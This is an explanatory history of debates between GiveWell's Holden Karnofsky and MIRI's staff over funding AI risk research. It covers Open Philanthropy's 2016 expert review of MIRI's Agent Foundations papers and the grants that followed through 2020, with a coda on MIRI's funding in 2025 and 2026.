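Karnofsky had defended a similar position in August 2013, in a phone discussion that jefftk (2013) transcribed in *Flow Through Effects Conversation*. Flow-through effects are a gift's indirect, long-run results, such as what a country gains over decades when fewer of its children die. Paul Christiano, a graduate student at Berkeley, had argued in an essay that hardly anyone understood these effects and that GiveWell should study them more. Karnofsky agreed that they mattered, but he thought GiveWell would learn less from an hour studying them than from an hour finding out which causes other funders had neglected. GiveWell could get a first answer in about 20 hours, by talking to two or three experts and reading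 what they sent. He didn't expect ever to trust a rough calculation about the next thousand years enough to drop a promising cause. According to MIRI (2013), everyone on the call thought research on flow-through effects would be valuable, but it might not get anywhere.

Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky worried that general progress, such as faster economic growth, might speed up dangerous work on AI capabilities more than safety work. They argued that many people can work on capabilities at the same time, while research on Friendly AI has to proceed step by step. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*, which includes Karnofsky's summary of the meeting, adds that they were much less sure of this than of their basic views about AI.

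Karnofsky compared progress to a giant wave that was very good for the world, and MIRI's concern to one fish the wave was carrying. He argued that if more people work on protective technologies than on dangerous ones, faster progress gives malicious people less time to get lucky. Yudkowsky answered that money for protection usually arrives only after something has gone badly wrong, and that faster progress would make the first accident worse and leave less time before the second. Karnofsky found this interesting and said he would think about it. Neither man had data, so a funder could conclude only that faster progress might either raise or lower the risk.

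### Whether the cause is neglected

Karnofsky complained that people kept sending him to "Astronomical Waste", an essay of about five pages by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argues that because so many people could live if humanity settled space, a utilitarian should simply try to minimize existential risk. Karnofsky objected that the essay never discusses neglectedness, meaning how little money and effort a problem receives compared with what would be useful. Spending the next dollar on an enormous risk can still be a poor use of money if other people are already funding everything that works.

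Yudkowsky agreed. He said that at some level of spending on existential risk, the next dollar would do more good elsewhere, perhaps at the Against Malaria Foundation, a bed-net charity GiveWell had recommended. He reread Bostrom's essay over lunch and found nothing incorrect, but he wished it had warned that charities devoted to existential risk aren't necessarily the best way to reduce that risk.

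Before they discussed the essay, Yudkowsky asked how much money Karnofsky would need to control before he tried to do something about bioterrorism, nanotechnology and AI, not necessarily through an existing organization. "I mean, less than Good Ventures has," Karnofsky replied. GiveWell's *Partnership with The Pew Charitable Trusts* explains that Good Ventures was its partner on GiveWell Labs, so the money was already within reach. Karnofsky called existential risks a great opportunity with far too little funding and said GiveWell would probably do something, but he wanted to examine more causes first. He did not name a sum or a recipient. Yudkowsky guessed that AI research would run out of good uses for money at perhaps $10 million a year.

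### Choosing between models of the world

A funder may also have to choose between worldviews that differ greatly in how much good a donation could do. One of Karnofsky's colleagues at GiveWell thought that nobody today could influence the far future and that donors should relieve present suffering. In MIRI's view, donors could do vastly more good than that.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a funder has $10 million. Spending it on bed nets saves 2,000 lives whichever view is right. Spending it on preventing catastrophe saves the equivalent of 1 billion lives if MIRI is right and does nothing if the colleague is right. The funder gives the colleague's view a 90% chance of being right and MIRI's 10%.

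| Rule | Bed nets | Preventing catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved by $10 million | 2,000 | 0.1 × 1 billion = 100 million |
| Money under a straight expected-value sum | $0 | $10 million |
| Money in proportion to probability | $9 million | $1 million |

Under the straight sum, prevention gets everything if MIRI's view has more than a 2 in 1 million chance of being right. The result depends almost entirely on the billion, the figure the funder knows least about. Under the proportional rule, raising the billion to a trillion doesn't change the split.

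Karnofsky said he was closer to giving such views equal weight, and he refused to favor the larger number just because it was larger. He thought always following the biggest number made it easier to justify, for instance, stealing money to give to charity. Yudkowsky compared Karnofsky's approach to Bostrom's "parliamentary" models, in which rival views get influence in proportion to their probability and then negotiate. He liked that the approach resists Pascal's mugging, but thought it would go wrong if everybody used it.

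His example was a lottery ticket that pays its holder $1 but has a 1 in 100,000 chance of costing someone else $1 million. On average, each ticket costs others $10 for every $1 it pays. Yet an altruist who considers only how likely each outcome is will buy it, because it is almost certainly harmless. Karnofsky answered that he treated well-supported probabilities differently from guesses, and that he would let the size of the stakes decide when he understood the numbers. This deals with the lottery ticket, whose odds are known, but he gave no test for when an estimate is well enough supported. He conceded in his summary that every explicit rule they considered seemed to have problems, though all three men still rejected Pascal's mugging.

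Karnofsky tried to describe his own method that June in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). A "cluster thinker" weighs many perspectives and limits the influence of the uncertain ones, so a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty counts for no more than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising.

Yudkowsky thought little of this mattered to the case for work on AI risk, because he considered an AI disaster likely. He asked whether he and Karnofsky disagreed only because they pictured AI developing differently. Karnofsky thought this was possible, since he believed AGI, if it came, was overwhelmingly likely to turn out well. If so, GiveWell could make progress by studying AI, without first settling the value of the far future. It began a brief investigation of AI risk the same month.

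### MIRI or the Against Malaria Foundation

The emails that MIRI published in February discussed whether somebody who cares about future generations should give to MIRI or to the Against Malaria Foundation. In Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky found it wildly unreasonable to think that the charity with the best-proven record of saving lives now would also happen to do the most for the distant future.

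Karnofsky said he had never claimed this. He imagined a dentist who knows nothing about Africa and wants to spend next week doing whatever would help it most. Karnofsky would probably tell him to spend the week working as a dentist. In the same way, a donor who understands bed nets but not AI should fund bed nets until he learns more. Yudkowsky called this "vastly more reasonable", though not necessarily true.

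Karnofsky didn't think reading MIRI's published work was enough to justify a donation, at least for someone without a technical background. He thought such a donor should either know MIRI's staff well, including how they had challenged their own views, or have made a serious effort to get the best criticisms from people who know AI. He compared the case in the Sequences to a get-rich-quick scheme, which a sensible person turns down without having to find the flaw. He also counted MIRI's continuing lack of impressive endorsements as evidence against it. The technical people he had met through GiveWell thought MIRI's arguments were wrong.

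Muehlhauser admitted that outsiders had little reason to trust MIRI. They would check whether accomplished academics agreed with it, whether its researchers had normal credentials, and whether it submitted its arguments to peer review, and the answer was "Mostly, no". But he also thought most AI experts had made snap judgments about a subject they hadn't studied, and that Yudkowsky therefore had little reason to defer to them.

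Yudkowsky used a past mistake of his own to warn against too much doubt. In 2009 he had suspected that economists understood too little for their policies to do any good. By 2014 he believed that if the US government and the Federal Reserve had shared his despair and given up, the country would have fallen into another Great Depression. Karnofsky replied that the rational choice depends on what a person knows. He thought the Federal Reserve was right to act, but that if Yudkowsky had been put in charge of it in 2009, Yudkowsky should have handed control back to its chairman, Ben Bernanke.

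Yudkowsky then separated three claims: that an intelligence explosion is coming and will kill everyone if it goes wrong, that nobody is on track to handle it, and that MIRI can help. Karnofsky divided the question differently. He accepted that AGI might arrive within 50 years but was less sure that it would transform the world, though he thought he might well come to consider that claim a good basis for philanthropy. He thought MIRI's weakest claim was that it knew exactly what the risks would be and which skills they called for. A funder who agreed with him could therefore support the cause without funding MIRI.

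Karnofsky's opinion of MIRI had improved since 2012. Muehlhauser was trying hard to engage experts, and the group had more technical talent than Karnofsky had realized. But Karnofsky and the technical friends he trusted most still thought MIRI was formulating the problem badly. He expected the best giving opportunity to look more like MIRI than like the Against Malaria Foundation, but since he didn't know which MIRI-like project it was, he thought funding bed nets was better than picking one at random. Muehlhauser predicted that after 1,000 hours of research Karnofsky would rank AI and biosecurity above asteroids, climate change and nuclear security. Open Philanthropy later chose both AI and biosecurity as focus areas.

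### Beckstead's follow-up

Nick Beckstead, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, continued the discussion by email and argued that a donor can put the long term first without believing that creating a life is as good as saving one (Beckstead, 2014, in *Conversation with Holden Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*). For example, if people managed climate change badly and made the future 1% worse forever, the loss could outweigh most short-term concerns. Karnofsky replied that this was a better argument for making humanity generally stronger, perhaps through bed nets, than for preventing extinction.

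Karnofsky also suggested that donors could reach most of the same conclusions without astronomical numbers, by valuing the prevention of extinction at five times the world's current population. Beckstead first thought this figure would make disaster refuges look obviously foolish, but then he did the calculation. With 10 billion people alive, preventing extinction would be worth 50 billion lives. If the risk of extinction is 1% and a $1 billion refuge removes a thousandth of that risk, the refuge saves the equivalent of 500,000 lives, at $2,000 each.

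Beckstead doubted that a real refuge would work that well, but his calculation makes January's argument about how many people might live in space much less important. Even if a funder places only a modest value on the future, the decision depends on the size of the risk and how far money can reduce it, and the funder can at least investigate both.

### The cause report of 2015

In its 2015 report on AI risk, Open Philanthropy listed the conversations with MIRI among the things that had informed its understanding. Its staff had started by asking, as Karnofsky had in his emails, why mainstream computer scientists hadn't engaged with the arguments about AI risk. They interviewed three senior professors of computer science between February and April 2014 and attended a conference on the subject. They found the published objections largely unconvincing and concluded that the risks were plausible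 and serious enough to prepare for. They still counted Karnofsky's argument about tools as one of several reasons for uncertainty.

The report listed MIRI, which had $1,237,557 in revenue in 2014, as one of five organizations in the field but did not recommend it. It highlighted research from Amodei and Steinhardt, who wanted machine learning systems that learn people's values, recognize when they are likely to be wrong, and cope with unfamiliar conditions. MIRI's research relied more on formal logic and philosophy. The report also said that governments' misuse of AI could be as important as losing control of it, and that MIRI had not concentrated on misuse.

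Funders had other ways to spend money on the cause. The Future of Life Institute had received about 300 applications, requesting nearly $100 million in total, for a grant programme that Elon Musk had backed with $10 million. Open Philanthropy later helped fund the programme.

By then Muehlhauser was a research analyst at GiveWell. The report referred readers to his collection of replies to critics of AI risk, but noted that he hadn't written it as part of his job. His move makes GiveWell's agreement with him somewhat weaker as independent support for MIRI's views.

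### Karnofsky's change of mind

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) described going from sceptic to advocate on AI risk. He had also changed his mind about the effective altruism community, which he had come to respect more, and about speculative projects that can't learn from quick feedback. On AI, his main question was why so few people with relevant expertise seemed worried. He had assumed that the experts had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to state them.

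Karnofsky explains what undermined this assumption in the longer version of Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, friends in machine learning gave him the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand, found its message very similar to MIRI's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, it received much favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a problem. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use his distinction between tools and agents against the book. He also came to think that reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, might make agents easier to build than tools.

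He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, and that he should be slower to treat a lack of endorsements as evidence against an argument. This reversed what he had written to Yudkowsky in 2014. He said the January meeting had helped show him that MIRI's staff didn't rely on tiny probabilities, and he thought MIRI had become a better-run organization. But he still endorsed most of what he had said about bed nets, and he rejected the idea that it is irrational for donors who care about future generations to pay for them.

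For a time, Karnofsky worried that the new attention had made the cause less neglected just as he was coming to believe in it. After a survey of the field in 2015, Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority in 2016. Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution would arrive within 20 years. His biggest doubt had long been whether anyone could do useful work so early, but conversations about open technical problems had eased it. He wanted leading machine learning researchers to take charge of that work. Few people at the existing organizations had much experience in mainstream AI research.

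## The 2016 research review and the size of the grant

After making AI risk a priority, Open Philanthropy still had to find out whether MIRI's research agenda was good. Karnofsky had said in 2013 that nobody had discussed this question. Nick Beckstead, by then an Open Philanthropy program officer, led the investigation, and Daniel Dewey, its program officer for AI risk, studied the research. They looked at Agent Foundations, MIRI's mathematical agenda on how a highly capable agent could reason and act reliably. Few people were clearly qualified to judge MIRI's problems, because it worked outside academia and the problems often fell between established fields.

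### The papers and their reviewers

According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, to judge what further hires might contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, who had since become a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy.

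Nate Soares, MIRI's new executive director, explained in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that MIRI's original list was slightly different. He had counted two of the five papers as a single result and had also listed a game theory paper. He gave that paper at least a 40% chance of impressing outside reviewers, more than he gave any paper the reviewers received.

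Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Google Brain researcher Christopher Olah served as technical advisers, and two of them read each of the four papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student, whose names it kept private. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, much of it talking with MIRI's staff. Finally, he, Beckstead, Karnofsky and the advisers spent a day comparing their impressions.

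The advisers had a history with MIRI. Steinhardt and Amodei had argued against its strategy in 2013, while Christiano had worked with its researchers and tended to be the most optimistic about them. It would have been hard to find people who understood the subject and had no such history, which is presumably why the review also included the outside academics.

MIRI presented its fifth result, on "logical induction", in person to Dewey and Christiano. MIRI found this result the most impressive, but no independent academic assessed it because MIRI had asked for confidentiality while Open Philanthropy was commissioning the outside reviews.

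### Probabilities for mathematical facts

Four of the five results dealt with "logical uncertainty". Ordinary probability theory handles a lack of information but not a lack of computing time. The 10^100th digit of π follows from the definition of π, so the theory gives the statement "it is a 7" a probability of either 0 or 1, even though nobody knows which. A sensible reasoner would give it a probability of about 1 in 10, and its probabilities for the ten possible digits would add up to 1.

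In "Inductive Coherence", Scott Garrabrant and three co-authors described an algorithm that takes a mathematical statement and a number n, which controls how long it runs, and returns a probability. As n grows, the probability converges, approaching 1 if the statement is provable and 0 if it is refutable. They also required the probabilities to behave in an orderly way along series of statements in which each one implies the next, and proved that an algorithm meeting all their conditions exists.

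Two outside academics discussed this paper in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). One noted that the running time is doubly exponential in n. If the algorithm took exactly 2^(2^n) steps, it would need about 4 billion steps for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6. The same reviewer suspected that nobody could work out, after a limited time, how close the current answer was to its final value. The other reviewer wanted a natural example in which this method gave a sensible probability and older methods did not.

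One of the advisers doubted that the paper had much to do with safety. Its conditions describe what happens eventually, so a system could meet them and still treat unproved claims as certain, as long as it would correct itself with more computing time. The adviser preferred work like double Q-learning, which addresses a popular training method's tendency to make systems overestimate their future rewards.

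Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness. But he was looking for a theory of good reasoning, not a program anyone would run, and he thought even a doubly exponential algorithm was progress over the existing ideal theories, which can't be computed at all. He also liked the work on double Q-learning, but expected other researchers to do similar work without MIRI's help.

### Judgments of progress

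Open Philanthropy reported that both groups of reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. They were most critical of "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", which is about predicting the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish. One outside reviewer thought any competent graduate student with some mathematical maturity could derive the main results "in a day or two". The other estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write out a correct argument. This reviewer also found gaps in the proof. MIRI later posted clarifications.

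The notable exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on the Löbian obstacle, the problem of self-trust that MIRI had raised in 2013. They used HOL, a logic for computer-checked proofs, to work around the obstacle for software that checks its own upgrades. In their scheme, software that can be upgraded n times approves a successor that can be upgraded n − 1 times. Longer chains of upgrades need stronger assumptions that very large infinite sets exist.

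The outside reviewer knew of no earlier general-purpose system that supported a chain of any chosen length. They guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, though one of them could probably finish the programming in well under a year. Nobody had tried the method on real self-updating software. An adviser called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research.

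Open Philanthropy asked its advisers to sum up the productivity behind all five results. It concluded that an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce about as much in one to three years, and that a supervised student would produce substantially more. The five results were a sample that favoured newer staff, which weakens a comparison that otherwise looks damning, given that MIRI had spent $1.65 million in 2015 alone.

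A donor who gave to MIRI in late 2016 called the comparison "bemusingly unfair" on the Effective Altruism Forum. He found it plausible that some of the most talented mathematics doctoral students at Oxford would produce this much, but thought the wording suggested a much lower standard. He also suspected that the reviewers had measured how hard the theorems were to prove and given too little credit for stating new problems precisely.

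Steinhardt answered that the reviewers cared a lot about whether MIRI had chosen useful definitions. He quoted an academic who asked why anyone should want the particular properties in "Inductive Coherence". The donor accepted that this was a larger part of the review than he had realized, but he was still more willing to give MIRI the benefit of the doubt.

### What MIRI had predicted

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict them. Soares gave these probabilities for the outside reviewers, with the warning that he hadn't thought about them very hard:

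| Paper | "Good" | "Meh" | "Bad" | Actual reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Unimpressed |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 8% | 57% | 35% | Negative |
| "Optimal Predictors" (unfinished draft) | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
| Fallenstein and Kumar | 10% | 65% | 25% | Impressed |

He was roughly right about the first three and wrong about the fourth. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the "Asymptotic Convergence" result incorrect. The reviewer who found the gaps did not call it incorrect, but wrote that the proof as it stood did not establish it.

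MIRI had also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had time for much more discussion. If that is true, an unimpressed review should change a funder's mind very little. As an invented example, suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that MIRI has made substantial progress, and that reviewers would be unimpressed 80% of the time if it has and 90% of the time if it hasn't. An unimpressed review would then lower the funder's estimate only to 47% (0.8 ÷ 1.7).

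Yudkowsky had offered a reason to expect this. He thought the ideas that would finally make an AI safe would have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who hadn't spent five years on the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." As in 2013, he thought most of the benefit came from stating problems clearly. He may be right, but a group that had found nothing could make the same argument. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to the reviews, apart from the long conversations it was already having.

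The reviewers' detailed comments were more useful than their overall verdicts. The reviewers found the gaps in the proof and pointed out related research that MIRI had missed. They also made mistakes. One asked why "Asymptotic Convergence" hadn't used a simple standard method, and Soares replied that the paper included an example built to show that method failing.

The reviewers could not easily see where a result might lead. Soares had said in advance that "Asymptotic Convergence" was exciting mainly in combination with "Inductive Coherence". "Inductive Coherence" gave a way to respect logical connections between statements, and "Asymptotic Convergence" gave a way to learn from patterns, such as the even spread of digits in π. The obvious methods for doing each conflicted, and MIRI's attempts to reconcile them led to logical induction, a more general way of assigning probabilities to mathematical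 claims before anyone has proved them. Most of the reviewers' comments treated each paper on its own, though one adviser noticed the conflict and thought something more exciting might come of it.

### Judgments of relevance

The advisers generally didn't think solving the Agent Foundations problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI. Some thought solutions would help but would be hard to find. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its low estimate of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative". It did not thoroughly review MIRI's newer agenda on machine learning, because MIRI had hardly started work on it.

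Soares didn't expect practical AI systems to reason by formal logic either. He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to make a very capable AI safe without understanding the principles of its reasoning. He was also more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

In 2017, Dewey estimated that if the work reached maturity and researchers did little else on safety, there was about a 20% chance that it would significantly help them build safe AI. He halved this to 10% because training AI systems to reason in ways people approve of might make the work unnecessary. He still wanted someone to fund it, since few others would and he took the confidence of MIRI's researchers seriously.

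The advisers' judgment has held up well, since the leading AI systems came from deep learning and basic research like MIRI's has not changed that. This doesn't show that Soares was wrong about the danger of building systems without understanding how they reason.

### Choosing $500,000

In 2011 the institute had told Karnofsky that it had no immediate plans for much more money, but by 2016 it had detailed plans. It was spending about $2 million a year and held $2.4 million to $2.6 million in reserve, about 15 months of spending. It expected $1.6 million to $2 million in revenue without Open Philanthropy's support. Soares said he would stop putting extra time into fundraising if MIRI could spend $3 million to $4 million a year and had two years of reserves. That budget would pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers and other staff. He would put any further money into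 prizes for solving open problems, for which he wanted $5 million.

MIRI was therefore short of its target by between $1 million and $2.4 million a year, not counting money to build up its reserves. Open Philanthropy considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers, but decided against it because of the review. It thought a case could be made for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

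Open Philanthropy settled on $500,000 for one year because it thought that sum would most accurately signal its attitude. It expected to recommend similar amounts for strong academics in the field, though not the very strongest. The grant also took MIRI's other contributions into account, so the similar amount did not mean that Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's research was as valuable as those academics' research.

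Its reasons for giving anything were these:

- It might have misjudged the research. Few people could assess it, Christiano had thought about such problems longer than the other advisers, and other funders were unlikely to step in if the work proved valuable.
- MIRI could draw more technical people into AI safety, and its unusual pessimism might help the field notice how standard approaches could fail.
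- Its research might improve, since many of its staff were new and some were turning to machine learning.
- It had written in depth about the problem of giving AI the right values as early as 2001, when few others did. The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some money for this.
- It had helped other researchers and organizations get started, including the Center for Applied Rationality, and might do more good in ways that were hard to predict.
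- It was ready to use the money and shared many of Open Philanthropy's values.
- Its senior staff had spent a great deal of time on the review. GiveWell sometimes paid charities for taking part in its investigations, and MIRI had put in several times the usual effort. Open Philanthropy also expected to ask for more of its time.

Past work and payment for time are reasons to give MIRI money even if its future research turns out to be useless. Open Philanthropy said that the payment for time would not justify the whole $500,000, but it did not divide the sum among its reasons, so an outsider can't tell how much was given in the hope that future research would be useful.

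Open Philanthropy also worried that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, and that MIRI's staff had very little hands-on machine learning experience. It saw a strong chance of renewing the grant after a year. It expected to look more closely after two years, when it wanted to see a clearer case for the research, impressive results in machine learning, or some new kind of benefit.

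MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest so far and told its supporters that the reviews were "generally negative". It found most of the criticisms reasonable, but said that logical induction had made it more confident in the earlier papers than the reviewers were. It suggested that if the reviewers couldn't see the papers' importance, either MIRI had explained it badly or it was hard for anyone to judge from the papers alone.

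MIRI's autumn fundraiser raised $589,248 of its $750,000 target, and further gifts made up the difference by late December. One critic of MIRI suspected that Open Philanthropy's doubts had discouraged some other donors. He also bet Carl Shulman $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would be no more favourable.

### The later grants

He lost, and the $1,000 went to MIRI. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support early, at two and a half times the previous yearly rate.

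| Grant for general support | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years |
| February 2019, with a later addition | $2,652,500 | Two years |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years |

Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI in 2017 mainly because of a very positive review of logical induction. It described the reviewer as an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety, and said it had never found anyone comparable who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. It now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

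Open Philanthropy did not publish this review, and staff told a reader who asked about it that they did not have permission to share the reviewer's name or reasoning. Outsiders could therefore check much of the evidence behind the $500,000 but not the main new evidence behind the $3.75 million. A funder who keeps consulting experts will also probably find an enthusiast eventually. Open Philanthropy concluded only that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable, and it was still sceptical after considering most of its advisers' opinions and arguments.

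After that, a committee set the amounts by combining its members' judgments. In Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), the staff wrote that they saw the pros and cons much as before, and Open Philanthropy repeated this in 2020. MIRI's funding had grown greatly while the published case for it had barely changed. MIRI (2020) said that $1.46 million of the 2020 grant came from a partnership with Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. Counting the rest of the 2019 grant, Open Philanthropy was now providing $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of MIRI's expected budget. The four grants total $14.6 million, not counting a separate $150,000 for retraining people to work on AI safety.

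### MIRI's work and funding in 2025–2026

MIRI turned to policy and outreach in 2024 and no longer concentrates on the kind of research that Open Philanthropy reviewed. MIRI (2024) reported that it was setting up several teams for its new strategy. MIRI says its recent output includes AI StopWatch, a news and analysis channel, and a memo collecting Chinese statements in favour of international cooperation on AI. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, in 2024, according to its *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*.

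Large gifts in 2020 and 2021 allowed MIRI to go six years without a fundraiser. In *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and to have $10 million in reserve. With a likely budget of $8 million for 2026, the reserve would last 15 months, about as long as its reserves would have lasted in 2016.

MIRI's 2025 fundraiser brought in $3.4 million of the $6 million MIRI hoped for, including $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) also announced $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune finances Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder. Open Philanthropy's last known general support grant to MIRI was in 2020, but this gift makes Moskovitz, its principal backer, one of MIRI's largest donors again.
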